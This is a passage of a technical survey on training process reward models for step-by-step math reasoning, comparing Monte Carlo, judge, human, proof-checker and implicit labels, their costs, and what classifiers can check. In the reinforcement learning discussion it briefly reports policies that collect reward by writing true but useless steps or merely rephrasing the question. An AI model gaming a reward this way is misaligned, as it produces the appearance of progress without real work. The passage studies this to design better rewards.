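Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of $q_t$. If the true chance of success is 0.5, fewer than 3 or more than 5 of the eight succeed about 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the usual loss treats $K_t/N$ as the true probability, so the PRM may fit the noise. It proposes treating the label as a count of successes in $N$ trials instead.

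More sampling makes the soft label more accurate but makes the hard label more lenient. If the completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^N$$

which is 57% for eight continuations and 99.9% for 64. With unlimited compute, every mistake that the completer can ever recover from would count as correct.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of successful continuations a step needed for a positive label, their PRMs got worse. ProcessBench F1 was 40.2 when one success in eight was enough, 36.6 when a step needed more than half, and 29.5 when it needed all eight. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives formally that, among steps with positive labels, those with the fewest successes are the most likely to be unreliable. A higher threshold therefore removes false positives,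 but it also turns correct steps on hard problems into negatives, and in this data the second effect must have done more harm.

### Cleaning Monte Carlo labels

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares Monte Carlo labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench to find where these errors fall. On problems that the completer seldom solves, the labels often put the first error too early, because the completer fails even when the steps so far are correct. On problems that it usually solves, they tend to put the error too late, because the completer repairs the first mistake and fails only after several have accumulated. Most of these late labels are off by only a step or two.

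Their remedy doesn't require a stronger model. They keep only problems that the completer solves fairly often, and they use soft labels for steps just before the apparent first error. They also divide each soft label by the completer's overall success rate on the problem, so that steps don't get low labels just because the completer is weak. A 7B PRM trained on 101,000 solutions labelled this way by a 1.5B completer scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. Adding solutions labelled by two other completers raised the score to 59.1. The same base model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

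The better of the two SCAN models has a higher average score than the PRM800K model, mostly because of grade-school problems, where it scored 80.9 against 68.2. But on the harder problems in OlympiadBench, it passed only 47.8% of flawless solutions, while the PRM800K model passed 87.3%.

To address false positives, Xie and colleagues use a 7B language model to judge whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. In the flamingo example, all three successes would count as failures, and the wrong step would correctly be labelled 0. This method raised ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3.

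The PRM was then retrained over several rounds, and any label that differed too much from the PRM's own score was replaced with that score. This raised F1 to 57.4. Replacing labels this way can only work if the PRM's scores are right more often than the labels they replace, so it depends on the judge having removed much of the noise first.

### Labels from a judging model

A language model judge can also produce the step labels by itself. Zhang and colleagues gave a 72B model each problem and solution and told it to analyse the paragraphs in order and stop at the first error. These labels target correctness directly, but they are only as accurate as the judge. Ding, Shi and colleagues object that such labels mainly transfer a large model's ability to find errors to a smaller one.

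Judges and people agree best where the question is clear. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for policies that search for documents and reason about them, using step labels from a 32B judge model. The research team checked 50 solutions, and 84% of their labels matched the judge's. A frontier model also checked the labels, and its agreement with the judge depended heavily on the type of step. Kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they provided useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, so the 0.12 is uncertain, but two capable models can evidently apply the same criterion and reach nearly unrelated verdicts.

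### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team ran the most informative comparison of label sources, training PRMs from one base model on different labels. Two of the PRMs used the same 860,000 samples, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with an LLM judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven benchmarks, on which majority voting averaged 66.2%.

| Labels | Samples | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
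| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best average F1 on olympiad problems with the least data, even though all of PRM800K's problems come from MATH. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed, and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting. One reason is that best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so it poorly measures how well a PRM judges steps.

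On grade-school problems, however, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for the Qwen data outperformed those trained on the judge's and the human labels, but it fell far behind them on Omni-MATH. This fits the difference between a completer succeeding from a step and the step being correct. On an easy problem, a good completer nearly always succeeds from a sound step, so failure is strong evidence of an error. On an olympiad problem, it often fails even from a sound step. The PRM trained on the Monte Carlo labels passed only 41.3% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels.

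Monte Carlo labels don't always make a PRM too strict, however. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data approved nearly everything on hard problems. The two sets of labels came from different problems, solutions and completers, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

The source of the labels also affects how well a PRM finds errors in solutions that still reach the right answer. PRMs trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of such ProcessBench cases, compared with 26.2% for the judge's labels and 22.2% for Monte Carlo labels on the same Qwen data. If a policy reached the right answer despite a mistake, the completer probably can too, and Monte Carlo labeling then gives the faulty step a positive label.

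Only the comparison between judge and Monte Carlo labels isolates the effect of the labels. The human-labelled PRM learned from different solutions, most of which the PRM800K team had chosen because they were convincing but wrong. Some of its 10-point lead over the judge-labelled PRM may come from that choice.

### Consensus filtering, and hard and soft labels

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels place the first error in the same place. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and a PRM trained on that subset scored 46.3, almost the same as a PRM trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

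The gain was much larger in a bigger experiment, which began with 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million after filtering.

| Training data | F1 with soft labels | F1 with hard labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 million samples, unfiltered | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| 1.5 million samples, filtered | 49.3 | 66.5 |

Without filtering, training on 860,000 samples gave a score of 40.1, and more than tripling the data barely raised it. With filtering and hard labels, going from about 350,000 samples to 1.5 million added 20 points. So noisy labels had kept the PRM from benefiting from more data. It is less clear that requiring two methods to agree fixed this, because the comparison doesn't include a PRM trained on 3 million samples with the judge's labels alone.

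The worked examples help to explain why hard labels are better only after filtering. In unfiltered data, either kind of label can be wrong. The flamingo error has a hard label of 1, meaning fully correct, while its soft label of 0.375 is closer to the correct value of 0. But a sound step on a difficult problem might also have three successes in eight, and then the hard label would be right and the soft label far too low.

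Filtering removes many solutions like the flamingo one, because the judge finds the error at step 2 and the Monte Carlo labels miss it. Most of the remaining steps with a few successes are correct, so rounding their labels up to 1 is now usually right. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a step is either correct or not, and that labeling a correct step with a fraction below 1 blurs the boundary the PRM has to learn. Part of the gap may also come from the losses, which were cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

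### Correctness or progress

All these comparisons assume that a PRM should detect errors. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, dispute this for search and reinforcement learning, where the purpose of a step score is to help the policy find a right answer. A policy may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution. They therefore reward a step for the change it makes in the chance of success:

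$$A^\mu_t = q^\mu_t - q^\mu_{t-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, the model whose chance of success is measured, and $q^\mu_t$ is that chance after step $t$. In reinforcement learning this difference is called the advantage, and a PRM trained to predict it is a process advantage verifier. A Monte Carlo label credits a step for a strong position that earlier steps created, and the advantage subtracts that credit. Suppose one step lowers a promising partial solution's chance of success by 0.05, and another raises a less promising one's chance by 0.20. A search that ranks the resulting partial solutions by chance of success can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one.

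The choice of prover is delicate because if the prover always fails or always succeeds, every step receives a score of zero. A prover can be made stronger by letting the policy try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt, which turns a chance of success $q$ into $1 - (1-q)^K$. If a good step raises the policy's own chance from 0.2 to 0.4, then with $K = 4$ the prover's chance rises from 0.59 to 0.87, and the step scores 0.28. With $K = 32$, both of the prover's chances are above 0.999, so the same step scores almost nothing. In search experiments with a 2B policy, $K = 4$ worked better than 2 or 32.

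Using the policy as its own prover doesn't help in reinforcement learning either, because the standard algorithm already computes the policy's own advantages from the final-answer reward. A prover weaker than the policy can help, and a 2B model was the best prover for training both 2B and 9B policies.

Search guided by scores that combined this progress with the policy's own chance of success was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the final-answer reward raised accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM and needed five to six times fewer samples. Search with the combined scores was also eight times as compute-efficient as search with the chance of success alone, which is good evidence that progress is more useful than ordinary Monte Carlo values. The main experiments didn't include a PRM trained on human or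 judge labels, so they don't show whether progress is better than correctness labels.

Whether step labels should measure correctness or the chance of success depends on how the PRM will be used. Correctness is the only suitable target for finding the first error in a solution, as ProcessBench requires, because a mistake that the completer can repair is still a mistake. The chance of success is enough for choosing among finished solutions by their final answers. The completer has nothing left to add after the last step, so the Monte Carlo label for that step records whether the answer is right, as an ORM's label does.

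Guided search needs to predict which steps will lead to the right answer, so labels that measure value or progress suit it better than correctness labels. Zhang and colleagues agree, although they defend correctness as the target for a PRM. When they used their 72B PRM to pick the best of eight candidates at every step, accuracy was 66.6%, barely above the 66.5% from choosing among eight complete solutions with an ORM. They suggest that the step most likely to be correct may not be the one that leads to the answer, and that combining both kinds of score could work better.

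In reinforcement learning, a policy can collect a reward for correctness alone by writing true but useless steps, the same problem that stalled the early PRM800K solutions. A reward for the chance of success can fail in a similar way. When Setlur and colleagues used values from a strong prover, they got policies that only rephrased the question, which leaves the prover's chance of success as high as before. A progress reward gives such a step roughly zero.

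### Labels from proof checkers

In mathematics and logic, software can label steps almost without error. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, FoVer, in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They had two small language models write step-by-step solutions in formal notation, then checked the logic exercises with the solver Z3 and the proofs about grade-school word problems with the proof assistant Isabelle.

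To check a logic step, the solver tests whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true at once. If they can't, the step is valid. For example, if a solution concludes "B" from "A" and "A implies B", the solver labels the step correct because "A", "A implies B" and "not B" can't all be true. If the next step concludes "C" from the same facts, the solver finds a case where the facts are true and "C" is false, so that step is wrong.

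The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on it and tested them on ordinary written mathematics from ProcessBench. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct step scores higher than a random incorrect one. It rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for the PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. These gains don't show that exact labels beat human ones, because the baselines are the same models without fine-tuning and AUROC is not comparable with the F1 scores above.

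The gains in choosing among solutions were smaller. With seven candidates per problem, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama-based PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen-based one. The Llama-based PRM also improved on subjects far from its training data. For example, it rose from 47.8% to 55.6% on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, while the Qwen-based one stayed at 58.4%.

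### Labels from expert routing

A more speculative source needs no answer key, judge or extra continuations. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, use the router's behaviour as a sign of confidence. For each step they compute the average probability that the router gave to the sub-networks it chose ($M$), the same average near the start of the step ($H$), and the variation within the step ($D$). After rescaling each of these to run from 0 to 1 within the solution, the label is

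$$C = M + H - D$$

A 30B mixture-of-experts model produced the labels, and a 7B model, RoCo-PRM, learned to predict them from the text alone. RoCo-PRM picks the lowest-scoring step in a solution, and the policy rewrites the solution from that step on. It was best or tied for best in all 30 combinations of five policies and six benchmarks, and its averages were 1.4 to 1.7 points above those of the strongest competing PRM. The competitors included a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. Label quality mattered more than PRM size, since using labels from the 30B model instead of a weaker one added 2.0 points, while increasing the PRM from 1.5B to 7B parameters added 0.9.

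These labels measure how settled the larger model's routing was, not whether a step is correct or makes progress. Deng and colleagues checked the routing signals against the scores of other PRMs, not against human labels, so the signals may share those PRMs' errors. Because of the rescaling, even a flawless solution has steps at the bottom of each scale, and scores can't be compared across solutions. Such scores are acceptable for choosing where to start rewriting, but a PRM trained on them has no natural threshold for deciding whether a solution contains an error.

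### If the labels were perfect

Most label error comes from implementation, and better judges, filtering and proof checkers all reduce it. The rise from 40.2 to 66.5 in the Qwen experiment shows how much bad labels can reduce performance. The gap between eventual success and correctness is inherent to Monte Carlo labelling, and more sampling can't close it, but a developer can avoid it by using another source of labels.

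Even error-free labels depend on how a correct step is defined. The third flamingo step, which does sound arithmetic on a false total, seemed to have no obvious correct label. FoVer would label it valid because its rule checks each step on its own, taking earlier results as given. Monte Carlo labeling would usually mark the same step as bad, since few continuations recover by then. Either rule can be applied consistently, but a PRM trained under one will look wrong to someone who expects the other.

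When step labels measure progress, even a perfect label depends on the prover. A step that helps a weak model may make no difference to a strong one, so the right label can change as the policy improves. This may matter less in practice. The provers that Setlur and colleagues used for reinforcement learning soon became weaker than the policy being trained, but the fixed verifier kept improving the policy.

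A step's correctness can also depend on text that the policy hasn't written yet. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of finding a whole number between 4.2 and 5.444…, where the solution rounds the upper limit to 5.44. Their PRM gave this step a score of 0.68, while the model without their training gave it 1.00. The rounding is strictly an error, but it is harmless here because the answer is 5 either way. If a later step had multiplied the rounded figure by a million, the rounding could have made the answer wrong. A PRM that scores the step when it appears has no access to the later steps, so whichever label it learned for such a step would sometimes be wrong.

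## The cost of labels and retraining

DeepSeek criticized PRMs partly for the cost of labelling and retraining. That cost depends on how expensive each label is to produce, how many labels the classifier needs, and whether the PRM needs new ones when the policy changes, as it may. These factors limit which PRMs a developer can afford to build, though none is an inherent limitation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still calls obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for PRMs.

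### What a label costs

Monte Carlo labelling takes a lot of compute because every step needs its own set of continuations. In a typical case described by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, a solution has ten steps and a model continues it eight times from each, so the labels take 10 × 8 = 80 extra generations. The exact number is 72, since nothing remains to write after the last step. Labelling the same solution for an ORM takes no extra generations, only a check of its final answer.

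The bill for a dataset of 860,000 solutions, the size the Qwen team used in its comparison of label sources, follows from averages in Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. They collected about a million solutions from Qwen models, with an average of 8.845 steps and 625 tokens. They assume eight continuations per step, each half as long as a full solution on average, because later steps leave less to write. That gives

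$$860{,}000 \times 8.845 \times 8 \approx 61 \text{ million continuations}$$

$$61 \text{ million} \times \tfrac{625}{2} \approx 19 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Writing the solutions themselves takes only about 0.54 billion tokens, so the labels cost 35 times as much as the text they describe.

A judging model uses far fewer tokens. It writes one check per solution, and in the same data a check averages 1,920 tokens, so the whole set takes about 1.65 billion. If the judge is larger than the completer, the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens.

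People produced about 800,000 step labels for PRM800K. If each label takes a minute, that's about 13,300 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one person. One minute is only an assumption, since checking a line of algebra can take seconds and checking a subtle claim much longer. At the same rate, labelling all 7.6 million steps in a set the size of Qwen's would take one person more than 60 years. But labels can be reused, and developers have trained many later PRMs on PRM800K without further labelling.

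### Searching for the first error

If training only uses the steps up to the first error, not every step has to be tested. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and continues it $k$ times from the midpoint. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the first half counts as sound and the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first half. The search repeats this on the remaining half until one step is left. For a solution of $M$ steps, this takes about $k \log_2 M$ continuations instead of $kM$. With 16 steps and $k = 8$, that is 32 continuations instead of 128.

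OmegaPRM also stores every continuation in a tree. Each one is a complete solution with a known result, so a failed one can be searched next. The algorithm gives priority to failures that branch off from a point where the policy usually succeeds, because a PRM that learns to spot those mistakes should be the most useful. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points, 75 times the 200,000 produced by labelling every step separately. Binary search accounts for a factor of about four at 16 steps, so most of the gain must come from reusing continuations. Many of the points therefore share a problem and opening steps, which makes them less useful than the same number of unrelated points. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the 15 million.

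Binary search for the first error relies on the labels being right. If all eight continuations from a sound midpoint fail by chance, the search moves to the first half of the solution and never tests the later steps. Step-by-step labelling would probably find successes at those later steps, which would show that the midpoint was fine.

The PRM trained on this data gave modest gains. Luo and colleagues report that it helped raise Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%, but majority voting over 64 solutions reached 67.2% with no reward model. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and using one trained on step-by-step Monte Carlo labels gave no improvement. The method saves compute, and on this test its data is at least as good as the alternatives, which take more labor or compute to produce. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) attributes the remaining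 inefficiency to fixed sampling budgets and proposes a search that adapts them.

### How many labels a classifier needs

Many labels don't improve the classifier, because it would already have predicted them. Duan and colleagues' method, ActPRM, therefore labels only the solutions that the PRM is uncertain about. Their PRM has one shared network with many scoring heads, each with different random starting weights, and they found that the benefit of extra heads levelled off at about 32. For every step, ActPRM computes the mean and standard deviation of the heads' scores. A step is uncertain if the mean gives neither verdict at least 95% confidence, or if the standard deviation exceeds 0.005. If any step up to and including the first predicted error is uncertain, ActPRM sends the whole solution to a judge, QwQ-32B, for labelling. It discards the rest unlabelled.

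In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3 with half the labels, the same score as training on all of them. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. Duan and colleagues then applied ActPRM to about 1.06 million new solutions. It selected 563,030 of them for labeling, 47% fewer than the full set, and the final PRM scored 75.0.

They also compare their labelling costs with those of other 7B PRMs, including Universal-PRM, which used a judge with four different prompts for each solution. The token counts below come from their formulas.

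| Labels | Solutions labelled | Tokens generated (billions) | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, Monte Carlo and judge | 860,000 | 20.7 | 73.5 |
| Universal-PRM, judge with four prompts | 690,000 | 5.3 | 74.3 |
| ActPRM, judge on uncertain solutions | 624,000 | 1.2 | 75.0 |

In this table, labelling for ActPRM takes 6% as many tokens as labelling for Qwen, but active learning explains little of the difference. A judge alone could have labelled all 860,000 Qwen solutions with 1.65 billion tokens, so nearly all of the difference comes from not using Monte Carlo labels. The Qwen figure is also probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues got their much better results from a pool of 3 million solutions, not 860,000. Labelling that pool with both Monte Carlo and a judge would take about 72 billion tokens by the same formulas.

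Active learning will never select a kind of step for labeling if the PRM is confidently wrong about it. The PRM's heads share a network, so they can easily make the same mistake.

The variety of the problems seems to matter as well as the number of labels. Duan and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K, which has many solutions to each of 12,000 problems, and it scored 56.0. It scored 67.3 when they trained it on 100,000 solutions to 100,000 different problems. They credit the variety, though the second set also had a different labeller and a different source of problems. Even with good selection, ActPRM needed about 62,500 labelled solutions to reach 68.0, and nine times as many again to gain the last seven points. Generative PRMs may need far fewer labels. *Process Reward Models That Think* describes one that learned from 1% of PRM800K's labels.

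### Step scores from final answers

The most radical economy is to do without step labels. Yuan and colleagues train what they call an implicit PRM, using only whether each solution's final answer is right. It needs two copies of a language model. One, the reference, never changes. Training adjusts the other, and the reward for a whole solution $y$ to problem $x$ compares the probabilities that the two models give to its text:

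$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.05 in the experiments. The model is trained like an ORM. The sigmoid of $r(y)$ is the predicted probability that the answer is right, so the model learns to give right solutions a higher probability than the reference does, and wrong solutions a lower one.

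A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms that belong to step $t$ gives that step's reward:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

If the trained model assigns a step twice the probability that the reference model does, the step's reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.03. If it assigns one-thousandth of the reference's probability, the reward is about −0.35. Neither model generates reasoning, so this is a discriminative PRM as defined here, although Zheng and colleagues classify implicit PRMs separately.

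Yuan and colleagues prove that the rewards up to step $t$ add up to

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

which is a kind of average of $r$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. With a very large $\beta$ it becomes the ordinary average, like a soft Monte Carlo label. With $\beta$ close to zero it becomes the reward of the best possible continuation, like a hard label. So the implicit PRM gets something like a Monte Carlo estimate without sampling any continuations.

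This result is weaker than it looks, because the average is over the model's own predicted rewards. It holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, and it makes the step scores accurate only if $r$ is accurate for continuations the model has never seen. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that the training loss constrains only the total score for a complete solution, so the division among the steps is poorly determined. Such a PRM can rank complete solutions of a familiar kind but still locate errors unreliably, especially in an unfamiliar format. The paper's remedy is to train the score after every token to predict the final result.

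The basic implicit PRM averaged 48.4% across three policies in best-of-N selection on MATH, compared with 47.8% for a PRM that Yuan and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same data. Data collection and training for the Monte Carlo version took 38.8 times as much compute. A version of the implicit PRM trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions reached 50.4%. The basic version still scored below majority voting unless the two were combined. Implicit PRMs do much worse at finding errors. EurusPRM, which uses this approach, scored 31.3 on ProcessBench in Duan and colleagues' comparison, while ActPRM scored 75.0.

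*Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), keeps the ordinary classifier and treats the quality of each step as a hidden variable. The classifier scores all $T$ steps, a formula combines the scores into one prediction for the solution, and the training loss compares that prediction with the final result. One suitable formula is the geometric mean:

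$$p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Training then works backwards through the formula to adjust the step scores. A small change in $r_t$ changes $p$ by $p/(T r_t)$ times as much, so the lowest scores have the most influence. For the flamingo solution, with scores of 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00, $p$ is about 0.66. The answer is wrong, so training has to lower $p$, and a small reduction in the second score lowers it about five times as much as the same reduction in the first. When an answer is wrong, training therefore mostly lowers the score that is already lowest. This helps if the classifier's first guesses are roughly right, but it could entrench a bad guess until other solutions correct it. The resulting PRM needs only one model at inference and is competitive in search and on PRM benchmarks, according to the paper.

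*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to a generative PRM. The model writes a verdict on every step, but its training reward depends only on its verdict on the whole solution.

All these methods train on final answers, so when a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake, they treat the faulty step as part of a success. Like OmegaPRM, they also still need an answer key.

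### Retraining during reinforcement learning

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy changes during reinforcement learning. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the PRM on new solutions, but this is very expensive because those solutions need step labels.

The most developed answer is PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference all start as copies of one model, so at first every token's reward is zero. Each round of training then goes as follows:

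1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the final answers. The algorithm drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
2. The PRM gives every token in the remaining solutions a reward.
3. The same solutions and results serve to update the PRM, as in ordinary ORM training.
4. The algorithm combines the token rewards with the final-answer reward and updates the policy.

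Both kinds of reward are relative to the other three solutions for the same problem. If only one of the four is right, the final-answer part is 1 − 0 = 1 for that solution and 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for each wrong one. The token part subtracts the other solutions' average from the PRM's rewards, then adds up the results from the current token to the end.

This loop requires no new labels, because the program has already checked the answers to train the policy. Monte Carlo labeling would need about 82,000 continuations per round for 1,024 ten-step solutions. Cui and colleagues took 282 seconds to generate the solutions on eight GPUs. If time grew in proportion to the amount of text, the continuations would add about three hours to every round, while updating the implicit PRM took 151 seconds.

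A training round with PRIME took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds with the final-answer reward alone. But PRIME needed only 40% as many rounds to reach the same training reward, so it was about twice as fast overall. After 240 rounds with PRIME, a 7B policy averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% with the final-answer reward alone and 28.8% before this training. Adding PRIME's rewards to three other reinforcement learning algorithms gave smaller gains of 1.7 to 3.6 points.

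Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, an algorithm that estimates the value of partial solutions by sampling during training. With a 1.1B model and 96 rounds, VinePPO took 13.9 hours to reach 18.4% on MATH problems, and PRIME reached 18.8% in 1.2 hours.

Cui and colleagues found that training a PRM in advance gave worse results than skipping that step. They trained one on 500,000 extra solutions, and when they left it unchanged after that, its accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones gradually fell as the policy learned. Even with updates, it did worse than a PRM that started as a copy of the policy and learned only from the policy's own solutions. The PRM doesn't have to be large either. For a 7B policy, PRMs with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

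PRIME largely resolves DeepSeek's objection about the resources needed for retraining, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers. In other subjects there is no signal to train its reward model on, so the method loses the main reason for using a reward model, which was to score work without a reference answer. Cui and colleagues measured the PRM's accuracy only on whole solutions, so their results don't show that the step scores are right. They note that the token rewards have a mathematical form known to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

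### The cost of scoring

The discriminative PRM has the compensating advantage of needing little compute to run. A language model has to write tokens one at a time, but it can read a finished text in a single parallel pass, which is all a classifier needs. By Duan and colleagues' averages, generating 64 solutions to choose from takes 40,000 tokens. A generative PRM would then write about 123,000 tokens to check them, while a classifier would write none. The difference matters even more in guided search, which needs new scores for several candidates at every step.

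Scoring a solution takes GPU time even when the reward model only reads it. When Yuan and colleagues timed best-of-N selection, scoring with ordinary reward models added 101% to the GPU time for a 7B policy, 71% for an 8B policy and 11% for a 70B policy. The first two figures probably overstate the increase, because the policies ran on software built for fast generation and the reward models ran on a general-purpose library. Scoring with an implicit PRM, which runs two models, took twice as long as with the ordinary ones, although Yuan and colleagues could sometimes drop the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy. For systems that handle many requests, Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight verifiers or a cascade, in which a fast scorer can handle most solutions and a slower one only the doubtful cases.

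## What a classifier can check in one pass

A classifier takes little compute to run because it writes nothing, but this also limits what it can check. Each layer of a language model updates the vector at every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has 28 layers, and each one processes all the tokens at once. A longer solution therefore gets more computation in total, but it doesn't get more layers. If a check needs a series of results that each depend on the previous one, the whole series has to fit into those 28 layers. A model that writes can work through a longer series, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers, while a classifier has only the text that the policy wrote.

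Each vector depends only on the text before it. So if checking step 9 requires a fact about step 2 that the network didn't compute while processing step 2, the layers at step 9 have to compute it.

The policy has often written down most of the intermediate results, so the classifier only has to compare neighbouring lines. The steps that are difficult to check are those where the policy left out an intermediate result.

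### A slip and a missing case

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) gives a solution that contains both kinds of error. The problem is to find all $x$ such that $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, and the only answer is 5. The table shows the scores from a PRM trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and from the paper's model, PQM, which is trained with a different loss.

| Step | What the policy wrote | Usual PRM | PQM |
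| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $x - 4 = \sqrt{11-2x}$ | 0.916 | 0.424 |
| 2 | $(x-4)^2 = (\sqrt{11-2x})^2$ | 0.882 | 0.487 |
| 3 | $x^2 - 8x + 16 = 11 - 2x$ | 0.848 | 0.482 |
| 4 | $x^2 - 8x + 5 = 2x$ | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| 5 | $x^2 - 10x + 5 = 0$ | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| 6 | $(x-5)(x-1) = 0$ | 0.489 | 0.002 |
| 7 | The answer is 5 and 1 | 0.399 | 0.001 |

Step 4 drops a minus sign; the right-hand side should be $-2x$. The error is visible from steps 3 and 4 alone. Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5 either, but it happens to have the factors that correct algebra would have produced.

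The answer is still wrong because the solution misses a case. Squaring gives the same equation whether $x-4$ equals the square root or minus the square root, and $x = 1$ belongs to the negative case. No line of the solution mentions this, so a checker has nothing to compare. It has to infer that squaring may have added a false root, then substitute $x = 1$ and find that $\sqrt{9} + 4$ is 7, not 1.

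That derivation is short, and 28 layers may well be enough to check it. A classifier can also learn from examples that squaring usually calls for a check. It would be harder to detect the omission in a proof that covers twelve cases but misses a thirteenth that only appears after a page of work. We can't tell from the scores in the table whether either model detected the missing case, because the sign error had already lowered the scores.

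### Removing the question

A classifier that can't always work out whether a step is valid may rely on how correct solutions usually look. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, argue that reward models do this. They altered the input to three PRMs and one ORM and measured how the scores changed. For a 1.5B PRM from the Skywork series, deleting the question changed the scores least, deleting half of the steps changed them more, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most.

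They report these changes only as plots, but they give numbers for their best-of-N experiments. The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions from a 7B Qwen maths model, and the Llama-based models chose among 8 from a 1B Llama model. Two of the published averages for the 7B PRM don't match its benchmark scores, so the table uses the actual averages of those scores.

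| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM 1.5B | Skywork PRM 7B | Llama PRM 8B | Llama ORM 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 65.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
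| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it correctly solves the problem. The first part of the table fits this conclusion, but it has a simpler explanation. Solutions tend to repeat the facts they use, so a reader can follow the arithmetic about Sue's flamingos without having seen the question. Deleting steps removes the text that the model is supposed to rate.

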